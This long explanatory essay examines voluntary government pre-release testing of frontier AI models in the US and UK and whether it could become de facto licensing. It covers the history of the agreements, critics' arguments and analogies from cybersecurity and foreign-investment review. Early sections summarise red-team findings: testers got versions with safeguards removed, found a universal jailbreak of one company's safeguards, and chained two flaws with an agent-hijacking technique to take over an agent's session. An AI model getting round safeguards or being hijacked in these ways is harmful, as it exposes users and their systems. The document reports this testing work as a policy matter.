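# Voluntary government testing of AI models and the fear that it leads to licensing

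## What is voluntary model testing, and what would make it a licence?

In voluntary model testing, an AI company lets a government body examine a model without being legally required to. The testing concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use at the time. Testing before a model's release is called pre-deployment testing. The testing bodies mentioned most often are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both need the companies' consent to test their models.

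Licensing means that a company may not release a model, or operate at all, without prior government permission. Preclearance is government approval of a particular model before its release. Licensing is de facto when no law requires permission but developers cannot in practice release a model without it. Since 2024, leading AI companies have let government testers examine their models, and think tanks, investors and some officials have warned that this will lead to companies needing permission. Judging that warning requires knowing what the testers do and what powers they have.

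### What a government tester receives and does

A tester needs more than the product customers will use. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so testing only the finished product shows how well the refusals hold but little about what the model could do without them. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute asked for two versions of each model: the one the company plans to release, and a "helpful-only" version that answers requests the other would refuse. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the institute chooses), and to talk regularly with the company's own evaluators. American practice looks similar. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement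 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI each described the access they had given on the same day in September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company provided models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, prototypes of its protective filters, a record of known weaknesses, and the live scores those filters produced. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) has a comparable list, and adds that the company switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that British testers could keep attacking. Little of this is available to an outside attacker, and much of it is commercially sensitive. UK AISI gives each company and each test a code name and restricts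 access to staff on a named list.

The British institute's tests cover help with chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, a model's ability to act on its own, effects on people and society, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The method that needs the fewest resources is a large set of questions that another AI model grades against an expert's marking guide. For cyber skills, the testers often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model by hand. In the most laborious studies, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search, to see how much the model adds.

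All this has to fit into the weeks before a release. UK AISI described a pilot scheme with three levels of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, a second round with some manual work takes another one to two weeks, and a full examination by experts can take several weeks more. To save time, the institute designs its tests and outlines its report before it receives the model.

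The findings then go to the developer, who decides what to do about them. CAISI, for example, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder take over the computer systems the agent was using in that session. CAISI told OpenAI at once, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Government testers also found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's safeguards, a way round them that worked across many requests, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards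 instead of patching that one flaw.

These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies had reason to present the partnership favourably. But in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST also credited CAISI's evaluations with the improvements and referred readers to the two blog posts.

No model passed or failed in any of these cases. UK AISI wrote that the science was too young for outside evaluation to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. A licensing office would need something close to that assurance, or would have to grant and refuse permission without it.

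### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

The US arrangement began on August 29, 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had led to the institute's creation. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would together research how to measure and reduce dangers, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in consultation with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

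Voluntary testing remained part of the institute's work after the change of administration in January 2025. On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI, and he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) still gave CAISI the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to study rival countries' AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

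On May 5, 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's instructions. By then, NIST reported, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break down the figure by company or by whether the tests took place before or after release, so it is unclear how many models CAISI tested before launch. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government could take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who work on AI and national security. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* puts more weight on research, describing plans for the company and NIST to develop shared datasets and methods for provoking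 unexpected behaviour in AI systems.

None of these agreements gave the government power to stop a release. NIST's announcements mention access, joint research, feedback and "voluntary product improvements", and a developer that disliked the feedback could still release its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier company.

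The testing body has since been given another name. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate has hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements with developers and the same three examples of risk.

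Its position within the government looks less settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, quoted two former officials as describing a request that staff report informally to a White House office. The centre then had no permanent leader and an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular AI systems no longer appeared. It still issued general guidance, including a draft for public comment on NIST's news list in early December. Some critics feared that politics would influence the findings,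 while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. A developer may also find it harder to refuse a request from the White House than one from a standards agency, even if the underlying agreement is the same.

### Four steps from access to approval

Between the agreements and a licence there are intermediate arrangements, and people who argue about "mandatory testing" often run them together. In order of how much they demand of the developer, the steps are:

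1. Voluntary access. The developer chooses whether to hand over a model and may release it whatever the testers find. The agreements of 2024 and 2026 belong here.
2. Compulsory reporting. The law obliges the developer to tell the government certain things, for instance the results of its own safety tests. Officials receive information, but they do not get to examine the model themselves.
3. Compulsory testing. The developer must submit the model to a government body, or to an examiner the government accepts, before release. It has to sit the test. It does not have to pass.
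4. Approval before release. The developer must wait for the government to agree, and the government may refuse. This is licensing or, where the decision concerns a single model, preclearance.

A government can skip steps or stop at any of them. In the United States, the legal basis changes at the first step after voluntary access. *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found it unclear what authority would let the president force companies through a vetting process, but found existing powers sufficient for a voluntary trial period. It also suggested that volunteering might help companies avoid heavier formal requirements, which would make voluntary access a substitute for the later steps. The Congressional Research Service treated a federal testing requirement as something for Congress to consider.

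The largest change for a developer is the move from compulsory testing to required approval, because the developer then loses the final decision on release. Compulsory testing can have a similar effect if a company must finish a test before launching and the testers have no deadline, because the testers can then hold the model back without ever refusing it.

De facto licensing is not on the list because it describes a mismatch between the law, which keeps access voluntary, and the behaviour of companies, which act as though they need approval. Official wording cannot rule that out. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for US government access to frontier models in June 2026. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but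 that clause does not cover what happens to a company that refuses access.

### Five questions to ask of any testing scheme

The American agreements do not require a developer to submit its model. In Britain, Anthropic used the same freedom when it declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The decision worried British officials, but the Cabinet Office still described the company as a partner, and Anthropic released the model. Because this was an American company refusing a foreign government, the episode is weaker evidence of what would follow a refusal in Washington.

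*Can the government stop the release?* Another department may have this power even if the testers do not. If that department consults the test results when deciding whether to block a model, the developer faces much the same obstacle as under a licence. So even if the agreement with the testing body is entirely voluntary, it may not fully show whether the government can stop a release.

*What happens to a company that refuses?* A right to refuse means little if using it would ruin the company. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a law firm's note on the June 2026 order, predicts that taking part might prove close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The prediction was not based on an actual refusal. A company that refuses might also lose sales.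 CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement, so a company that hopes to sell to the government has a motive to cooperate.

The answers to those three questions show whether testing works as a licence. A licence can be tolerable or ruinous to plan around, depending on how predictable it is.

*Is the standard published?* A developer that knows the threshold can test its own model months ahead and fix what falls short, instead of guessing what will pass. The White House announced on August 3, 2026 that it had finished its voluntary framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the measures that testers would use. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS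 News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a test for cyberattack skills could help an attacker, but secrecy for any reason makes it harder for developers to predict whether their models will pass.

*Is there a deadline, and an appeal?* Under a purely voluntary agreement neither matters much, because the company can launch while the testers are still working. Once a release depends on the result, a deadline limits how long testing can delay it. The June 2026 order sets a limit of a kind, providing for government access of up to 30 days before a developer gives the model to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it ahead of the general public. Some findings will be mistaken when the science is as young as UK AISI described, and an appeal would let someone other than the original testers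 correct them.

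## Who warned that testing would turn into licensing, and what did they argue?

Many of the people who warned about AI licensing in 2026 did not object to the testing agreements. In early May they attacked a formal approval system that, according to press reports, the White House was considering. From June they worried about what officials might do with a voluntary system. A smaller group distrusted voluntary arrangements in general, a complaint that predates the testing programme.

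### Warnings from 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson wrote *The Problem with AI Licensing* for the Federalist Society. The paper criticised explicit licensing, including proposals for an "FDA for algorithms". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States, and both sides still use the comparison. Thierer works at the R Street Institute. Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. Both institutes favour light regulation.

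A month later, seven AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included audits of their systems before public release. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, a Hudson Institute commentary, answered with the old military adage "never volunteer for anything". But Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private-Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance* (2023), welcomed the commitments as soft law (voluntary standards that no court enforces), because companies and officials can revise it faster than Congress can revise a statute.

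That autumn, after President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, Thierer warned that it would let agencies "gradually convert voluntary guidelines into a sort of back-door regulatory regime". He expected inaction in Congress to make this easier. The first testing agreements came ten months later, so his prediction was about voluntary guidelines in general. The R Street Institute's *Safety First* reproduces his comment.

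On March 21, 2024, Thierer (2024) told a House subcommittee that Biden's order misused the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law for encouraging production, to hold back some kinds of AI development. The order required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, which is compulsory reporting rather than testing. In the same testimony, Thierer praised NIST's voluntary risk framework. Chilson (2024), testifying in the House that month, objected that the order imposed new burdens on software developers without authority from Congress.

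The dispute extended to testing when Congress considered writing the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, into law. In the summer of 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved by voice vote a bill to authorise the institute, MeriTalk reported. In the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Senator Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, attacked the AI bills under consideration. He argued that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products, place former employees in government, and then applaud the new bureaucracy. He called this regulatory capture but did not mention testing.

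In October 2024, ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an AI policy group, urged Congress to authorise and fund an institute for research and pre-deployment testing. Paul Winfree, a budget official in Trump's first White House, replied in National Review with *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024). He wrote that Congress had never authorised the institute and that it had taken $10 million from a fund meant for upgrading government technology. He described the letter as a demand for power to regulate the industry, although ITI and ARI had asked for research and testing. Winfree assumed that a testing body would become a regulator but did not explain how. The statute he opposed would also have resolved his legal complaint by authorising the institute.

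The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected to Biden's policy more broadly. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes at length from their July 2024 podcast, in which Andreessen read out Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order and Horowitz endorsed it. Horowitz compared regulating AI in advance to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) reproduces an undated post in which Andreessen said Biden's approach would impose "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists". Techdirt is hostile to both men, but it quotes their own words. Neither quotation mentions government testing. Horowitz wanted regulation to wait until there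 was something to regulate, and that view is compatible with wanting officials to test models, since testing is one way to find out whether there is.

Trump rescinded Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025. The compulsory reporting ended and the voluntary agreements continued, so for more than a year these critics had much less to oppose.

### False security

The argument revived in the first week of May 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that it would hold back Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit security flaws in software. On May 4 the *New York Times* reported that the White House was discussing a formal review of new models. CAISI announced its three new agreements the next day. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the government might let companies release such models once they were "proven safe,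 just like an FDA drug". Most of the think tanks that protested that month were responding to the proposal for compulsory review rather than to CAISI's voluntary programme.

One warning came from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which published *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) on May 8. Lyons argued that a government certificate gives "at most a false sense of security". He distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so researchers can measure its dangers and limit them. But people can give a language model an almost unlimited range of inputs, and nobody can assign a probability to a failure that nobody has imagined. Lyons noted that developers with full access to their own models have not managed to stop them from making things up, and he doubted that a government office could do better at certifying them. He added that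 compliance costs would favour large companies over start-ups.

Chilson also used the phrase "false sense of security", in a Politico newsletter that Encode, an AI policy group, reposted. He said a laboratory can reveal only so much about a general-purpose technology that people will use in many different settings. The newsletter quoted some people outside the free-market camp who shared part of this worry. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, stressed that developers have to keep monitoring and modifying a model after its release. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that many of the worst risks come from the way companies use models internally. An extra barrier to release does not address those risks, and it lengthens the time a company has a powerful model that no outsider can study.

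Some scholarship also supports the objection. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) concluded in *An FDA for AI?* that approval regulation, "simplistically applied", suits frontier AI badly, partly because the harms are so uncertain and partly because it is hard to define the product a regulator would approve. But they did not rule it out, and they thought better testing methods could help with some of these problems.

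This is a strong case against certifying models as safe, and UK AISI has described the limits of its own work in much the same way. It is a weaker case against letting a government block models it has found to be dangerous. Testers who cannot show that a model is harmless can still show that it does something harmful, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. In Lyons's own example, Anthropic withheld Mythos because its in-house tests had shown what the model could do. If tests before release were good enough for that decision, uncertainty alone does not explain why a government could not act on similar ones.

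Lyons's remaining claim is that companies know their models best and will police themselves to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, said something similar in September 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline developers. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". Mythos supports the idea of self-policing, but it is one decision by one company. Liability also works only after the damage is done, and if these models are as powerful as their makers claim, a single release could do irreparable damage.

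### Delay and the race with China

Castro, who had welcomed the 2023 commitments, made the fullest argument about speed. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) observed that developers often measure a model's development in months, while federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Writing on X for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), he warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley" (quoted in Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). In his article, Castro opposed a rule that would require companies to get permission, but he supported CAISI's testing and wanted Congress to fund it more generously.

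Aircraft certification is among the slowest processes to which testing could be compared. UK AISI's pilot tests took between a few days and several weeks. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Fox Business that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks", and worried about the country's chances in the AI race only if the process became a bloated bureaucracy. Even Sacks came to accept a short review. The draft of Executive Order 14409 allowed 90 days of government access, but the version Trump signed on June 2 allowed 30. In a post reproduced in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks called the change a "game changer" that would let American companies comply without delaying their releases.

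A short, fixed delay also wouldn't necessarily slow development, because a developer can work on its next model while the government examines the current one. A reliable 30-day wait would make each release a month later, and the company would lose a month of sales and of learning from users.

Critics argued that delaying American models would help China. Castro wrote that other countries would keep producing frontier models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download, and that American companies would bear burdens their foreign rivals escaped. Horowitz had said in 2024 that he agreed with Trump that a Chinese victory in AI would mean "a very bad world". Cruz accused Congress of handicapping American companies on China's behalf. In May 2026, Sacks predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, and he favored strengthening American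 computer systems instead of constraining American companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*.

One claim is that American review cannot keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, because foreign models will soon supply them. That may well be right, but it is also a reason to give the government early access. If the country has six months before others catch up, its defenders can use that time to repair weak systems. Toner argued that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, should have had Mythos early for this purpose. This argument does not imply that CISA needs a veto.

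The second claim is that review would make the United States lose its lead. This assumes that rivals face lighter rules, but China's developers face a stricter system at home than anything Trump signed. Since 2023 China has required public-facing generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register with the state. Chinese companies have remained competitive under that system, so requiring approval before release does not by itself make a country uncompetitive. They might have done better without it, though, and rules for services offered to the Chinese public may not hinder a model released for download abroad.

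### How a voluntary review might harden

The June order kept access voluntary, so anyone who still feared licensing had to explain how an optional review could become unavoidable.

Aaron Poynton, an AI executive, gave the most detailed account, in the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026). He published it on June 1, the day before the signing, and was criticising the earlier draft with its 90-day window. He argued that once the government offers a preferred route, companies' lawyers begin to ask whether skipping it creates a legal risk, investors ask whether taking part is a sign of responsibility, and federal agencies ask whether they should favour reviewed models when they buy. Even without an order from officials, he wrote, "the optional path becomes the expected one" before long.

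Poynton gave no example of a lawyer, investor or agency doing this. Procurement is the most plausible of his routes, because CAISI already has a memorandum with the federal purchasing agency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a similar concern in 2026 about a bill that would rely on voluntary standards and private auditors. It warned that government-approved practices might become effectively mandatory once purchasing rules and liability norms referred to them.

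Castro had in mind a more deliberate step, in which officials could write limits on deployment into the government contracts that many developers hold. He wrote that developers have generally not objected to giving the government access, and that the important question is what happens afterwards. Contract limits would make releases uncertain without any formal licensing. They would have little effect on companies that sell nothing to the government, so this danger is narrower than the one Poynton described.

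Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics was more concerned about secrecy. On the day of the signing, he praised the order for keeping review voluntary in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). But he warned that a review built on classified benchmarks and final decisions by federal officials was "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later". The process was designed to keep dangerous tools from adversaries, but he argued that officials could use it to slow the release of defensive tools or put pressure on lawful content. Outsiders would struggle to notice such a change if they had never seen the original standard. Stout also doubted that models need to be reviewed one at a time, because their ability to find software flaws seems to grow gradually.

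In May, Sacks told Trump that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory, according to a Politico story relayed in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the worry about a later administration persisted even after officials had rewritten the draft to forbid licensing. In a public post on June 2, Sacks acknowledged the concern that the order "could morph into an 'FDA for AI'" but said the text expressly forbids this. By then, he had won the shorter window, the voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

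None of those concessions resolves his point about a later administration. Thierer had noted in 2024 that a new president can change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen", and that applies equally to a clause forbidding licences. But a president who wanted compulsory testing could also order it without a voluntary framework, and would face the same doubts about legal authority. The framework would mainly help the president in practical ways, because the benchmarks would already exist and companies would be used to handing over their models.

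Other reactions to the signed order were milder. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI)'s *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews approved of the order's rejection of licensing and preclearance, but cautioned against turning voluntary collaboration into "an unofficial system of AI governance". His CEI colleague Jessica Melugin saw room for future overreach. Neither explained how it would happen. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, hoped the framework would remain voluntary. Two days later, RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) supported "truly voluntary collaboration" on cybersecurity and asked officials not to turn the order into de facto regulation when implementing it.

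Thierer thought the word "voluntary" was already misleading. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quoted him on the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and on his fear that officials would extend their control from security to content. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, set a different threshold in 2026, arguing that testing becomes licensing when the reviewer gains the legal power to say no. By that definition, the June order created no licence. By October, though, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the still unpublished framework a de facto licensing system.

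Hardening is at least not automatic. When Trump signed the order, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were 21 months old and still voluntary.

### Favouritism and pressure on speech

Castro also argued that once a company needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". His example was a dispute earlier in 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War over how the department could use the company's models. He wrote that the dispute would have gone very differently if the government could have held up every commercial release by Anthropic.

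Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, described how the government's leverage over AI companies might grow. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on May 7, Loesel (2026) attacked the interagency review that the *New York Times* had just reported, which he took to require government sign-off. He argued that if the government stands between a company and its revenue, it can extract concessions. At first it might demand safeguards against building cyber weapons, but under a later administration the demand could become "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

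Loesel cited China as a precedent. In 2022 its government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for generative AI. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned registration into licensing. This shows that officials can turn a modest requirement into a power to block models, but it is weak evidence about voluntary testing because Chinese companies had to register from the start. Carvao, who thinks an American safety review could gradually become licensing if nobody limits it, also stressed that China's system is closely tied to political control of information.

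The United States has a legal barrier that China lacks, because the First Amendment forbids most prior restraint, or requiring official permission to publish. Castro compared AI models to publishing and mentioned the long disputes over the rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review. Thierer told Politico that supervising releases might conflict with the same principle, though he conceded that a regulator could probably define safety in ways that mostly avoid speech. The June order seems to do this, since it covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, and testing whether a model can break into a computer does not measure its politics. Officials could still delay a model on security grounds and use the delay to seek changes to its content. A classified benchmark makes that hard to detect or disprove.

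The worry about favouritism has firmer support in the order itself. Crews objected to the role it gives the government in selecting trusted partners. Just Security pointed out in June that the National Security Agency can designate a covered frontier model through a secret procedure. The government and the developer could then restrict the model to trusted partners indefinitely. The chosen partners would benefit, and their competitors might never learn why they were left out.

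Critics soon had an actual case to argue about when, in June, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models and Anthropic temporarily shut them down. Thierer said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic", and he did not want officials to single out companies that were out of favour, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) cited a Politico story that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc measures worse than anything Biden had proposed.

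Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute drew the broadest conclusion. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (July 17, 2026), he called the evaluation system "a licensing system in disguise" and thought it might be worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds and within limits Congress has set. A formal process would also require officials to publish their reasons and allow an appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private over a standard that nobody outside the government had seen.

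Londoño's claim that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation goes further than his evidence. Anthropic, by its own account, had worked with officials on testing the model and had received assurances that it was safe. The episode therefore suggests that cooperation does not protect a company, but it does not show what would happen to one that refused. An administration that wants to punish a developer could also use export controls or declare the company a supply chain risk, both of which he mentions, even if CAISI and its tests did not exist.

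### Voluntary testing as the alternative to a licence

Loesel called CAISI an "off-ramp", a way for the administration to get what it wanted without coercion. He took up a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The government could then identify threats and prepare for them without a new law. Londoño had made a similar argument on May 29 in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He described CAISI as an "early alert system" and its agreements as a guardrail that did not require licensing. Chilson supported the May agreements because the government may know things about foreign adversaries, or about its own computer systems, that a company does not.

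Loesel argues that a government that can learn about dangerous models through voluntary testing has less reason to demand power over them, while Poynton argues that voluntary testing starts the expectation of approval. Both cannot be right about the same programme, and which one is right depends largely on what officials do when they find something alarming in a test. If they pass the finding to the developer and warn the people who run vulnerable systems, testing takes the place of a licence. If they ask the developer to wait, and developers learn that they had better agree, Poynton's account fits better.

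By July Londoño was no longer satisfied with the voluntary system, although he objected to the White House's conduct and not to CAISI's tests. He had seen officials restrict a model without a statute, so he now asked Congress to pass one, with clear criteria that covered only significant risks and with checks on the officials who applied them. Winfree, by contrast, had asked Congress in 2024 not to give the institute a statute, because he expected one to entrench a regulator.

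## How could a voluntary test become a requirement, and has this happened in other fields?

Poynton predicts that an optional review of AI models will become unavoidable. We can compare this prediction with what happened to long-running voluntary US government programmes in cybersecurity, foreign investment and genetically modified food. AI policy also has an example from 2023, when a compulsory reporting rule followed a set of voluntary promises by about three months. These programmes became more binding in different ways and to different degrees, but one privacy scheme never did, although its sponsors intended it to.

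### Government purchasing and budgets

A president usually can't impose new duties on private companies without Congress, but can give orders to federal agencies directly. Those agencies are large customers, so a rule for the government can end up applying to the companies that supply it.

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a set of practices for managing the risk of computer attacks, took this route. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), a commentary for the Federation of American Scientists, traces its history. In 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to write the framework, and NIST published it the next year as voluntary guidance for private infrastructure companies. Congress then gave NIST a continuing role in overseeing the framework but kept its use voluntary.

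Federal agencies already had information officers responsible for security and inspectors general who audited it every year. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganized the audit questions around the framework's five main functions. Agencies still did not have to adopt the framework, but their auditors were now assessing them against it. In 2017 President Trump ordered every agency head to use the framework and to report within 90 days on how the agency was managing its cyber risks. An agency that did badly risked a cut in its technology budget. The Congressional Research Service noted that the previous administration had not given agencies such an explicit instruction.

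According to NIST, Trump's order made the framework mandatory for federal agencies, while most other organisations still use it by choice. Some companies require it of their customers or suppliers, and Liu adds that procurement rules extended it to government contractors. In 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service, some critics of Obama's order feared that it would bring more regulation of private companies under existing laws. Twelve years after NIST published the framework, it remains voluntary for private infrastructure companies as a whole.

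For AI, the equivalent would be an instruction that federal agencies may buy only models that CAISI has tested. A developer could still sell an untested model to everybody else, but it would lose government business. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues told clients to consider such losses even though the June 2026 order contains no penalty for staying out. They thought a company that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts, in getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and in the selection of trusted partners.

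Research grants can have the same effect as contracts. In 2007 the US Department of Agriculture announced a voluntary quality scheme to help developers of genetically engineered crops comply with the rules for field trials. Some members of its advisory panel feared that the scheme would become "de facto mandatory" if agencies considered participation when awarding research money, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. They were concerned mainly about universities and others with limited resources. This pressure would probably affect the largest AI developers least, because a company with many private customers can more easily do without government money.

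Liu contrasts the cybersecurity framework with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration published in 2012. It set out seven rights people should have over their personal data, which companies were to honour through voluntary codes of conduct. Obama said he would work with Congress to put the principles into law, and in 2015 his administration drafted a bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry called the bill an excessive obstacle to innovation, while privacy advocates complained that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored it, and it never became law.

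Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The government could pressure agencies through their budgets and contractors through purchasing rules, but it was not Facebook's customer and did not pay for Google's computers. This is plausible, though two cases are too few to establish it. The privacy scheme also needed a vote in Congress, unlike the order to agencies, and the draft bill had displeased both sides. At the least, the episode shows that a president can intend to turn voluntary principles into law and fail.

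Liu thinks the government has this leverage over AI companies because it already buys a great deal of AI and the companies value the reputation that federal contracts bring. Liu wants officials to use that leverage, and calls the June 2026 order "a good place to start" but thinks they should not stop there. Supporters and opponents of a binding rule therefore expect it to come about in much the same way.

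### The threat of later action

A company may volunteer for a review because it fears what the government could do later if it does not. US review of foreign investment worked almost entirely this way until 2018.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025) explains that the parties to a deal notify the committee even when they don't have to because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", which limits the committee's power to reopen the matter. If they don't notify the committee, the deal stays open to review indefinitely, and the president can order the buyer to sell.

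The buyer can face such an order long after the two businesses have merged. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the social media company Musical.ly in 2017 and built TikTok's American operations on it. Trump ordered ByteDance to give it up in 2020, though the government never enforced the order.

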